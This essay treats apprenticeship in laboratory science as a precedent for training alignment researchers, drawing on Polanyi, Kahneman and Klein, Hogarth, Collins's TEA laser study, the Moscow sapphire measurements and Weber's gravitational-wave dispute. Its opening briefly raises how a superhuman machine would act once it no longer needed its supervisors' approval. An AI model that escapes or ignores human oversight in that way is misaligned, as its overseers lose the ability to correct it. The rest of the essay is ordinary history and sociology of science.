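# Apprenticeship in laboratory science, surgery and chess as precedents for training alignment researchers

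## What a research mentor tries to pass on, and when judgment can be learned

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to check whether they do. Their work includes empirical research, which tests claims by running experiments on models, and conceptual research, which uses argument to study systems or situations that nobody can test yet. One conceptual question is how a machine far more capable than its supervisors would behave once it no longer needed their approval. Many people enter the field by working under a more experienced researcher, and mentors often point to older apprenticeships as models, such as those in laboratory science, surgery and chess.

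A small decision shows what such a mentor has to teach. Suppose a junior researcher trains a language model to give shorter answers and finds, in two training runs out of three, that it also agrees more often with users' false statements. She can pursue the result, or she can treat it as an accident of her set-up and spend the month on something else, as she had planned. Her mentor looks at the plots for a minute and tells her to pursue it. When she asks why, the mentor says that the effect is large and odd. That is true, but it was also true of a result the mentor told her to drop in the spring.

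A research mentor tries to pass on research judgment, the skill of choosing questions and experiments and deciding what results show, which many researchers call research taste. Since the mentor cannot reduce it to a rule, the junior researcher has to learn it by apprenticeship, doing real work beside someone more skilled and taking on more responsibility as she improves. Much of what she learns is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through contact with others and which has not been or cannot be written down.

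The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may ride well while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. People rely on many small particulars to attend to the whole they make up, and lose the whole when they turn to the particulars, as a batsman misses the stroke if he looks at his bat. He thought intellectual skills have the same structure. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher. In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi held that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including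 some that the master does not know he follows.

Polanyi was not clear about whether anyone could ever state those rules. *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, finds two readings in his work. The weak reading is that people can follow the rules without anyone stating them, and the strong reading is that nobody could state them even in principle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a person can know how to do something without being able to explain how they do it, but that there must be an explanation.

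Some evidence partly favours the weak reading. Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers drew out a range of cues by patiently interviewing them about particular incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs seen in infected adults. The interviews were worthwhile because the nurses' knowledge was correct. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

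### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and did so if it seemed to work. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain when making them.

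Both accepted the view of Herbert Simon, a pioneer in the study of chess skill, that intuition is simply recognition. A person notices a cue in the situation, and it reminds them of something in memory that contains the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

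A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but good bets pay off over time and players can learn to spot them. The future price of a single share isn't predictable in this way, because any public information that could predict it has already moved the price. Long-range political forecasting seems equally hopeless. Philip Tetlock studied it for about fifteen years and found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

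Kahneman and Klein also drew on a review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether their experienced members had real expertise. He found it in physicists, mathematicians, test pilots and livestock judges, but stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor, for example, may read accounts receivable well but be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. On that view, asking whether a mentor has good judgment is too broad, and one has to ask about particular tasks.

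Even people with real judgment apply it inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model applies the same weights every time. The mentor who said "drop it" in the spring and "chase it" now may have noticed a difference that neither the mentor nor the junior researcher can name. But the change may also be noise, and two cases are too few for the junior researcher to tell.

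The psychologist Robin Hogarth supplied the usual terms for good and bad learning environments. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) calls an environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. Weather forecasting is largely kind, because a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it fell.

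*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates a wicked environment with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century was known for diagnosing typhoid at a very early stage by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because he was not washing his hands and was carrying the disease from bed to bed. The feedback from every case confirmed his method, so more experience could only make him surer of it.

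Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their main example is a personnel manager who hires on a test score and never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, their good work will look like evidence for the test. If the pool of applicants changes without the manager noticing, the old lesson stops applying. A larger sample may not help, because the new cases can be skewed in the same way.

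The junior researcher's decision has this kind of gap, because if she drops her result, neither she nor her mentor will learn what it would have shown unless someone else happens to find it.

### Six conditions for learning judgment from a teacher

Kahneman, Klein and Hogarth were mainly concerned with how people learn from their own experience. An apprenticeship also involves a teacher, which adds further requirements. Together with theirs, these make six conditions for assessing any apprenticeship.

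1. An agreed test of success. Teacher, learner and outsiders all need a way of telling whether the work succeeded, and they need to accept the same one. Otherwise the learner gets opinions about the work and no feedback from it. Agreement does not make a test sound, however. The typhoid doctor's test was whether the patient fell ill, which would have satisfied almost anyone who did not know about his hands.

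2. Quick and frequent feedback. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may hear plenty about their short-term judgments, while news of their long-term failures is, in the words of Kahneman and Klein, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." People in that position can become good at one part of the job and feel equally sure of themselves in the rest.

3. A teacher whose mastery is proven independently of reputation. "To learn by example is to submit to authority," runs a passage of Polanyi's that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints. The apprentice has to imitate the master before being able to judge whether the master deserves it, so it matters a good deal whether anyone else has checked. Chess players have ratings that rest on their wins and losses against other rated players. Few occupations have anything like that, and researchers who study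 expertise in the field mostly rely on the opinion of peers. Kahneman and Klein accept this where the consensus reflects something objective, as when firefighters agree that a blaze would have spread less under another captain. The typhoid doctor, for his part, had an excellent reputation.

4. A teacher who can step in before an error does harm. This condition belongs to apprenticeship more than to the psychology of intuition. Learners get feedback on their own decisions only if they make some, and beginners often decide wrongly. Where a mistake could cost a life or a year's work, few supervisors will let a beginner decide anything unless they can see the error coming and take over. A teacher can also correct what Hogarth and colleagues list as the "hot stove" effect: people avoid an option that once turned out badly, and so never discover whether the bad outcome was typical.

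5. Long shared work. If experts cannot state what they know, the learner has to be present while they use it, and often enough to see a pattern. An essay on the blog Nintil quotes the book *Apprentice to Genius* on how young scientists come to sense which problems are important: "by smiles, frowns, and exclamations over years of a close working relationship." The essay itself is less convinced that contact is indispensable. It proposes that a large library of examples, each with its context, could speed up the learning of expertise, and offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

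6. A task that stays much the same. Patterns that a learner picked up last year have to hold this year, and the teacher's patterns are older still. Kahneman and Klein give the case of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structure had suffered unexpected damage. Their experience of other fires had not taught them the rules of that one. Change does less damage when it follows a pattern of its own, as the seasons do, since people can learn the pattern.

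Some of these conditions matter more than others. Kahneman and Klein treat a regular environment and practice with good feedback as necessary for skilled intuition, and the test of success, the feedback and the stable task all bear on those two requirements. The conditions about the teacher matter once there is something to learn. A good teacher can help students find the regularities in a kind environment faster, and can sometimes arrange practice so that feedback arrives sooner, but cannot teach anyone to predict share prices, which lack regularities that a student could learn.

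### Skill, judgment and confidence in a result

If the junior researcher spends her month on the odd result under her mentor's supervision, she may get better at running and debugging training runs, a technical skill comparable to the manual skill of a surgeon or instrument builder. She may get better at telling which anomalies are worth investigating, which is judgment. Or her mentor's belief that the effect is real may simply make her confident in it too, which can happen without her improving at anything.

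The sociologists of science Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, make a related distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge. Scientists need bodily know-how to build and handle their equipment, and social knowledge to judge how skilled and trustworthy other scientists are. Collins and Evans argue that in novel research, judgments of competence are the only way to choose between conflicting results. Both kinds of knowledge are passed on through contact, but the learner can't check them equally well. Someone who has learned from a colleague how to build a laser can switch it on and see whether it works, but may have no comparable way to test the colleague's view that a certain laboratory's measurements are sound.

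If the typhoid doctor had taken a student, the student would have learned the real manual skill of examining a tongue by touch, and how to predict typhoid from what he felt. His patients would have fallen ill as he predicted, so he and everyone around him would have taken his accuracy for judgment. He would also have become as certain as his teacher.

His certainty would have felt the same as a good diagnostician's. Kahneman and Klein report that no subjective sign separates a correct intuition from a faulty one. People's confidence often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence tends to produce strong conviction. People with strong convictions speak assertively, and others believe them more than they should. An apprentice who spends years beside such a person is heavily exposed to this. Kahneman and Klein advise anyone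 weighing a judgment, their own or someone else's, to set aside how sure the person feels and ask whether the environment has regularities to learn and what chance the person has had to learn them.

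## Building a laser that written instructions could not convey

In 1971 Harry Collins was a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex. He was looking round the science laboratories for a dissertation topic when he came across some physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, and he decided to study how people learned to make one that worked. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes what he found at a dozen laboratories in Britain and North America.

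Collins had never heard the term "tacit knowledge" when he began the study. He thought of the physicists as learning a language, an idea he took from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. In Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), an interview about his career, he recalled that a referee for the journal told him he was really writing about Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, so he put the phrase in the title.

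### The device

A laser works by feeding energy into a material until light passing through it sets off more light of the same kind. Mirrors at either end send the light back and forth, and some of it escapes as a beam. In a carbon dioxide laser, the material is a gas, and an electric current through it supplies the energy.

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure. At very low pressure an electric current can spread evenly through the gas, but above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure it usually collapses into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas untouched. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec, which Collins calls "Origin", announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. No laser announced before then had run above about half an atmosphere.

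Origin's builders used pulses of current too short for an arc to form. They also sent the current across the laser instead of along it, so it had a smaller gap to jump and needed less voltage. The design was therefore called "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", or TEA. The first version had a row of pins facing a bar. In a later version, the double-discharge laser, a small preliminary discharge prepared the gas for the main pulse. Origin had built both by the autumn of 1968 but kept them secret for two years.

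A small laboratory was enough for this work. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and several of the lasers would fit in one room. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days, while a double-discharge laser might take several weeks because its parts were harder to machine.

### How Collins traced the know-how

At each laboratory he visited, Collins asked for the names of others making TEA lasers. By the summer of 1971 this had led him to seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. To check for groups that nobody had mentioned, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the Science Research Council, and looked for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three of the seven laboratories, the applications four and the citation search one, but none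 of the searches found a laboratory he didn't already know about.

Five of the seven laboratories were university departments and two belonged to the government, including a defence laboratory he calls "Grimbledon". Four were working on the laser itself, and the other three mainly wanted the beam for other experiments. He interviewed their members at length and toured the laboratories. Visible differences between the lasers helped him work out what each group had learned and from whom. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

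He preferred this to a questionnaire because scientists often forget where they got an idea. They are even less likely to name the source of something they do not know they have learned.

### What travelled on paper and what travelled with people

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Most British physicists first heard of the device in January 1970, from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "plywood laser", named for the plywood box that held the gas in one version. The first journal article came out that June, after a referee had rejected an earlier submission as not particularly interesting. By 1974 about thirteen papers a quarter cited it. Physicists could learn from these papers who had done what, but not enough to build the laser themselves.

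Groups learned what written instructions could not convey from laboratories with a working laser. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how between laboratories. In four of them, someone worked at the source laboratory for a time, such as on a visiting fellowship or student placement. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls, and one visit was often not enough. A group would come home, build a laser that failed, and then call or go back.

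Every laboratory that taught another had already made a TEA laser work. Respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built one, and both failed. Collins had only these two cases, both second-hand, but they help to rule out the explanation that successful learners had only needed someone well-informed to question.

Access to a teacher depended heavily on who knew whom. Six of the twelve transfers followed earlier exchanges of information, for example about other types of laser, and in five more, people at the two laboratories knew each other at least indirectly. One of these five came about because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man to someone in another department of the source laboratory. The twelfth began with only a letter, and that link was very fragile at first.

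### Details the teachers did not know mattered

Many years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave his best example of what the papers left out. A TEA laser stores electric charge in a large capacitor and releases it in a sudden pulse through the electrodes. The wire between the capacitor and the electrodes has inductance, which resists rapid changes in current and increases with the wire's length. If the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode is too long, the current builds up too slowly and the laser doesn't work.

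A circuit diagram shows the lead between the capacitor and the electrode as a line, but doesn't show how long the lead should be. Because the capacitor was big and heavy, physicists working from the diagram stood it on the bench, which made the lead too long. Those who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, as they had seen others do.

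In Collins's 1974 paper, a spokesman at Origin says he looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought quite insignificant. He said he could see this only because of previous experience. A visitor without that experience could have examined the same laser closely, with a helpful host, and missed the transformer's importance.

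The electrodes caused the opposite trouble. In one design they had to follow a curve called a Rogowski profile, which keeps the electric field even. The source laboratory supplied the equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found it impossible to make the electrodes to that standard. But another British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

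The teachers did not understand their own lasers, so they overlooked important details and insisted on unnecessary precision. The double-discharge laser grew out of attempts to improve the pin-bar model. Its builders replaced the pins with fins, got poor results, and added trigger wires to disturb the electric field. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had expected. One respondent had four contradictory theories of how such lasers worked. Another said laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because they ran perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which day. One British group built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a successful laser. It didn't work, they couldn't tell why, and they gave up.

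The laser is poor evidence for Collins's 1974 argument that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. Once somebody has noticed that a long lead stops the laser working, the instruction to keep the lead short fits in a sentence. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book, Collins conceded that much of what the laser builders knew was tacit "for no deep reason", for instance because somebody was keeping a secret or did not realise what the other person needed to hear. This fits the weak reading of Polanyi, on which people follow rules that nobody has yet stated. Whether the rules could be stated in principle made little practical difference to a physicist in 1971, who still had to go and see a working laser.

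### What people chose to keep back

Hosts deliberately withheld some of what visitors failed to learn. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, and nearly everyone first told Collins that anybody could come and look round. Some admitted to holding back only when he pressed them on technical details. One scientist said his hosts at another laboratory had shown him roughly what their apparatus looked like but not how they managed to damage mirrors with it. Collins was allowed to see that apparatus, presumably because he was not a competitor.

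A subtler method was to answer every question but volunteer nothing, which worked because visitors seldom knew which questions to ask. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists also held back in print. They wrote early articles mostly to establish who had been first, and a member of Origin said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

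Rivalry kept most of the British laboratories apart. The six laboratories other than Grimbledon formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these the two laboratories did not know of each other's work on the laser. The interviews gave them the names, but none of them got in touch. Collins later passed on news of useful progress from one laboratory to another, and nobody followed it up. University groups feared that a larger laboratory would pick up their ideas and advance faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead, and had enough resources, not to worry about this, so it became the main British source of help until the number of enquiries became a burden.

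Secrecy can explain articles with little detail and some of the wasted visits, but not why a source laboratory would insist on precise electrodes when banister rail would do, or why people at Origin had thought the transformer unimportant. Collins (2001) later separated the two problems more clearly in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, which classifies what passes between scientists through contact. He distinguished deliberate concealment from habits that one experimenter copies from another without either noticing that they matter.

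When a host never mentions the capacitor lead, the learner often can't tell whether the host is protecting his advantage or has never thought about it. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) argues that secrets deserve more attention than Collins's theory gives them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. The remedies differ, though, because a rival who changes his mind can reveal a secret in one conversation, while a host who doesn't know why his laser works can only let the visitor watch and hope that he copies the right things.

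### How far the evidence goes

Contact with a successful builder seems to have been close to necessary for building a working laser, but far from sufficient. Collins later called it "a very clean result" that everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and those whose lasers failed had not. The 1974 account is less clean, since some learners relied partly on the telephone and many attempts failed even after a visit.

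The study was also small and relied on people's memories of how they had learned, though the events were fairly recent. Collins does not count the groups that tried to work from print alone, or compare their skill and funding with those of the groups that arranged visits. A well-connected laboratory may have had better technicians too. Nobody tested whether the visits themselves made the difference by giving similar groups either the papers alone or the papers and a visit.

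A laboratory could also build the laser without a teacher, as Origin did. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built double-discharge lasers no more than six months after Origin did, although the simpler pin-bar design had apparently not occurred to them. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Contact saved people from rediscovering what someone else had, perhaps unknowingly, already got right.

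He also warned that the case was "probably untypically suitable" for his argument. The technique was so new that physicists could not have learned much of the know-how as students. In an older field they would already have had it, and the published instructions might have seemed complete. Much of the know-how was also built into objects that a visitor could see. Theoretical work has few such objects, and theorists tend to say that they learn mainly from formal publications. Collins replied that people can be unaware of a source that matters to them. That is reasonable, but the laser study contains no evidence about theorists.

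Better instructions might have changed the result. While Collins was writing, the *Review of Scientific Instruments* published an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a machining tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. Its members began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

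Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a post on a business blog, quotes a later passage in which Harry Collins says that even papers with machining instructions and part numbers were not enough to build a working laser. This goes further than his 1974 paper, where the one attempt he describes to build from a detailed article was unfinished and no longer relied on print alone. Success would not show that the article was sufficient, though it might show that a good article can reduce the contact a learner needs from several visits to a phone call.

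By 1974 a physicist could also buy a TEA laser. Two Canadian firms had bought rights to make versions of it, and one was having some success selling them to scientists. The only British buyer was a laboratory that had failed to build its own. The inventors gave the manufacturers engineers' drawings and continuing advice, so the firms still had access to people who had built one, but customers who only wanted to use the laser no longer needed that access.

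### Construction skill and judgment

The physicists who went to see a working laser were trained researchers who had already decided to build one. That decision took some judgment, but they didn't need a mentor to make it because they had read that a laser of this kind could be built. Origin's builders had been in a harder position, since they kept on with trial and error despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Collins doesn't describe anyone learning that kind of judgment from them.

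Visitors brought home mostly construction skill, such as where to mount a capacitor. The Origin spokesman who noticed the transformer showed something closer to research judgment, since everyone else was ignoring it. But he credited his own experience, and there is no sign that he could pass the ability on. Teachers did pass on to learners the judgment that electrodes needed precise machining, but it was wrong.

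Thornton (2013) objects more sharply in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubting whether the short lead involved knowledge at all. The builders who copied it did not know that its length mattered, and neither, apparently, did the people they copied it from. Nobody was responding to the length, which was just a feature of the design that survived copying.

The objection matters most when the design changes. Suppose a laboratory that has copied the short lead wants to rearrange the laser to make room for another instrument. Physicists who understand why the capacitor sits where it does will keep it close to the electrode, but those who have only copied the arrangement may move it and not know why the laser has stopped working.

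Some learners went beyond copying. By the time Collins wrote, Grimbledon had perfected its own distinctive design, and laboratories across the Atlantic were learning from it. But Grimbledon had originally been only a few months behind Origin, so its success is weak evidence that it learned judgment from anyone else.

### The laser and the six conditions

The TEA laser meets the first of the six conditions for learning judgment from a teacher better than the other five. A working laser produced an infrared beam that could make the laboratory wall smoke, so the builder, the teacher, a rival and a visiting sociologist could all agree that it worked without needing to know why. Collins saw this as one advantage of the case, because it let him tell which laboratories had learned the technique.

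A working laser could still have serious faults. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs recalls those he tried to fix as a young researcher at Essex. Around 1974, a TEA laser's power could change substantially from one pulse to the next, the discharge gave off an enormous amount of radio noise, and many models fired only once or twice a second. Builders could measure these faults too, so they had a shared way to check improvements after a laser first worked.

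Once the parts were in place, the builder could get quick feedback by switching the laser on. If nothing happened, though, the test didn't show why. The fault might be a lead that was too long or a badly shaped electrode, and the group with the exact copy never found out what was wrong with theirs. A teacher was most useful when a laser failed, because he could suggest where to look.

A working laser also showed that the teacher could build one, whatever his reputation, though not that he understood it. Few learners had a teacher on hand to prevent mistakes, but mistakes mostly wasted time and money, and a group with enough of both could try again.

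Most of the learning took much less shared work than a traditional apprenticeship. Eight of the twelve transfers involved no long stay at another laboratory, and learners could go home, test what they had picked up, and come back with a more specific problem. They could do this partly because the physics stayed the same even as designs changed, so a lead that was short enough one month would still be short enough the next. When a teacher's advice was wrong, as it was about the electrodes, a learner could try something else, such as a piece of banister rail, and see whether the laser worked.

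## When the result itself is in doubt: sapphire, gravitational waves and psychology

A physicist whose TEA laser failed in 1971 knew that such lasers could work, because other laboratories had them running. Many learners don't have that assurance. When they can't reproduce what a teacher reports, they may lack a skill that the teacher has, or the teacher may be wrong, and their failure looks the same either way. Physicists had this problem with a result about the vibrations of sapphire crystals, which was right, and with one about gravitational waves, which was wrong. Psychologists have had it with well-known experiments that other laboratories could not repeat, and most of the effects reported in those experiments seem to be very small or absent.

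### A crystal that rang for too long

A struck bell rings until its vibration loses its energy. Physicists measure how slowly this happens with the quality factor, or Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The sapphire cylinders in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a vibration takes between four and five minutes to shrink to half its size if the Q is 50 million, and about 37 minutes if the Q is 400 million.

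From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs in sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. The number mattered because physicists were planning new detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that general relativity predicts, and mirrors made from a high-Q material would add less noise to a detector's signal.

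Collins, who was studying the gravitational-wave physicists, describes some reasons they had to believe the Moscow claim. It broke no physical law, and errors would rarely make a Q look too high, because many things can drain energy from a vibrating crystal without the experimenter noticing, but very few can feed energy in at exactly the right frequency. Braginsky was also well known in the field, and the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had in effect sponsored him in the West for two decades.

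But Western physicists knew little about Russian laboratories, and one of the Moscow group's early results had led to a public dispute that never fully ended. They also couldn't rule out that the crystals themselves were special, because early Russian work on sapphire had been for missile guidance and the Moscow group did nothing to clear the matter up. The group could also have cheated easily by putting a false time scale on the chart.

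In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a high Q. The Glasgow physicists worked on it for three weeks, with twenty different suspensions, and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

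Collins remarks that an exchange like this would almost count as disproof of a paranormal effect, but the Glasgow group kept believing Checkhov. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and they worked together in the laboratory for 90 hours in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West, and they got a similar result from a crystal grown in America. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

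### What the visits passed on

To measure Q, the physicists hung the crystal in a loop of thread, clamped its ends above the crystal and pumped the air out of the chamber. An electric field set the crystal ringing, and a laser tracked the movement of one end of the crystal as the ringing died away. Energy could leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, and keeping these losses small took skill. Collins used the case to illustrate five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through personal contact.

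1. Concealed knowledge is what a scientist keeps back, or what a journal has no room to print. The Glasgow group pumped out its chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. A published paper would be unlikely to mention the vacuum used in exploratory runs.

2. Mismatched salience means that two groups pay attention to different details, so the host doesn't know what to mention and the visitor doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow physicists hung their crystals on threads about as long as those planned for a full-sized detector. Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, because a short thread is less likely to have a natural frequency that matches the crystal's and draws off its energy. A diagram in a book by the Moscow group did show a very short thread, but a reader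 could easily take it for a rough sketch.

3. Ostensive knowledge is what a person can show but not put adequately into words. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where the thread entered it, without cutting it. Physicists had already described this in print, but they had no vocabulary for how much care it took. The Glasgow group learned that by watching Checkhov adjust the clamp by tiny amounts, again and again.

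4. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance neither side has noticed, like the laser builders' short lead. Collins puts part of the choice of thread here. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk. The Russians knew from trial and error that other silks gave lower Qs. The leader of the Glasgow group came to think that silk helped because it was soft, and so made the exact design of the clamp less critical.

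5. Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge covers abilities such as speaking one's native language grammatically, which people exercise without knowing how and learn only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Collins found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

One technique could involve several of these. The Moscow group wrote in its book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but didn't say how much to use. Checkhov rubbed lard into a thicker thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it to leave a thin greasy line. He then rehung the crystal in the fine silk, placing the silk along that line. With too little grease the thread stuck and slipped, and with too much the crystal wobbled. Experimenters judged the amount by eye. Checkhov's other method was to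 run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked for some of the Glasgow physicists and not for others, so they began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on each thread.

The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to take that as the answer. Checkhov would go on varying the set-up for days before he accepted such a figure. In many experiments this would be dangerous, because people who keep adjusting their equipment until they get the number they expect may get it whether or not it is true. It was reasonable here because nearly every fault lowered the Q, so the highest reading was probably closest to the truth.

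### Trust before success

The Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were correct within a few days of arriving in Moscow, about a year before they saw a high Q. Collins concludes that they managed to repeat the results only because they already trusted them, since they would probably have given up otherwise. This reverses the usual order, in which scientists come to trust a result after others repeat it.

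The group had some reason to trust Checkhov. He correctly predicted whether a change would improve or spoil the reading, so they could check him on small predictions while the large one kept failing. Their leader also said that he and Checkhov thought the same way and hardly needed words, but this is much weaker evidence, because a sincere, skilful physicist with faulty timing equipment could have made the same impression.

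The better evidence came from measurements that the Russians did not make, on a crystal they had not supplied. The Stanford measurement was still not fully independent, because the physicist who made it had learned the method alongside Checkhov. But in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results, using tungsten wire.

Collins thought that papers could partly replace a visit if they reported how many attempts a result took, both at first and after practice. In his imagined example, a group needs 17 months and about 165 day-long runs for its first success, and now needs about seven two-hour runs for each new sample. A reader who has failed thirty times could use those figures to decide whether to carry on. One physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers took so much patience to line up that you would never believe they worked unless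 you already knew they did. Collins conceded that, under the existing conventions of scientific writing, admitting such difficulty would look like weakness.

The number of attempts would not show that a result was true. In a field where chance can produce a striking result, one success after 164 failures should make readers more suspicious rather than encourage them, so they would still want to know the number.

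### Weber and the experimenters' regress

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first operating detector of gravitational waves, a large aluminium bar that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. To guard against local disturbances, he looked for pulses that appeared in two bars far apart at the same time. From 1969 he reported more of these coincidences than chance would produce. His rate was about a thousand times higher than the rate calculated from general relativity. Other physicists still took him seriously enough to look for the waves themselves, but six other experiments found nothing.

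Collins interviewed the physicists during the 1970s and found in their dispute a circle that he named the experimenters' regress. It runs as follows.

1. To learn whether gravitational waves of this strength reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. To learn whether a detector is good, they check whether it gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if the waves are there, and no signal if they are not.
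4. Whether the waves are there is what they built the detector to find out, so they are back where they started.

Weber could therefore say that the other detectors were not good enough, and his critics could say that his results came from noise and mistakes. This circular argument does not arise with a laser, because everyone agrees on what a working laser does.

Physicists usually try to resolve such doubts by calibration, which means feeding a detector a known signal and checking that it responds. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's own method of analysis failed to detect such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. In a note on his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins argues that even this test need not have settled the matter, because people could dispute whether an artificial pulse acts on a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave.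 He thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting the test.

Collins held that when no test can force a decision, scientists eventually break the regress by negotiating among themselves, and that their careers, social ties and the usefulness of a result for future work all influence the outcome.

The main philosophical reply came from Allan Franklin of the University of Colorado. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), he points out that Weber's critics, who found no signal, also exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They even analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method, in case their own method had missed the waves, and still found nothing.

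Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. Critics accused him of adjusting the threshold at which a pulse counted until he got the largest effect. Garwin and Levine showed in a computer simulation that this could produce a signal where there was none. One of his most persuasive early findings was that the pulses followed a 24-hour cycle, which matched the times when his bars pointed towards the centre of the galaxy. But gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours, and it later disappeared.

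By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus against Weber. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Franklin co-wrote, calls this a reasoned judgment, even though there was no formal rule for how many errors were too many. Collins replied that he had never argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication was impossible.

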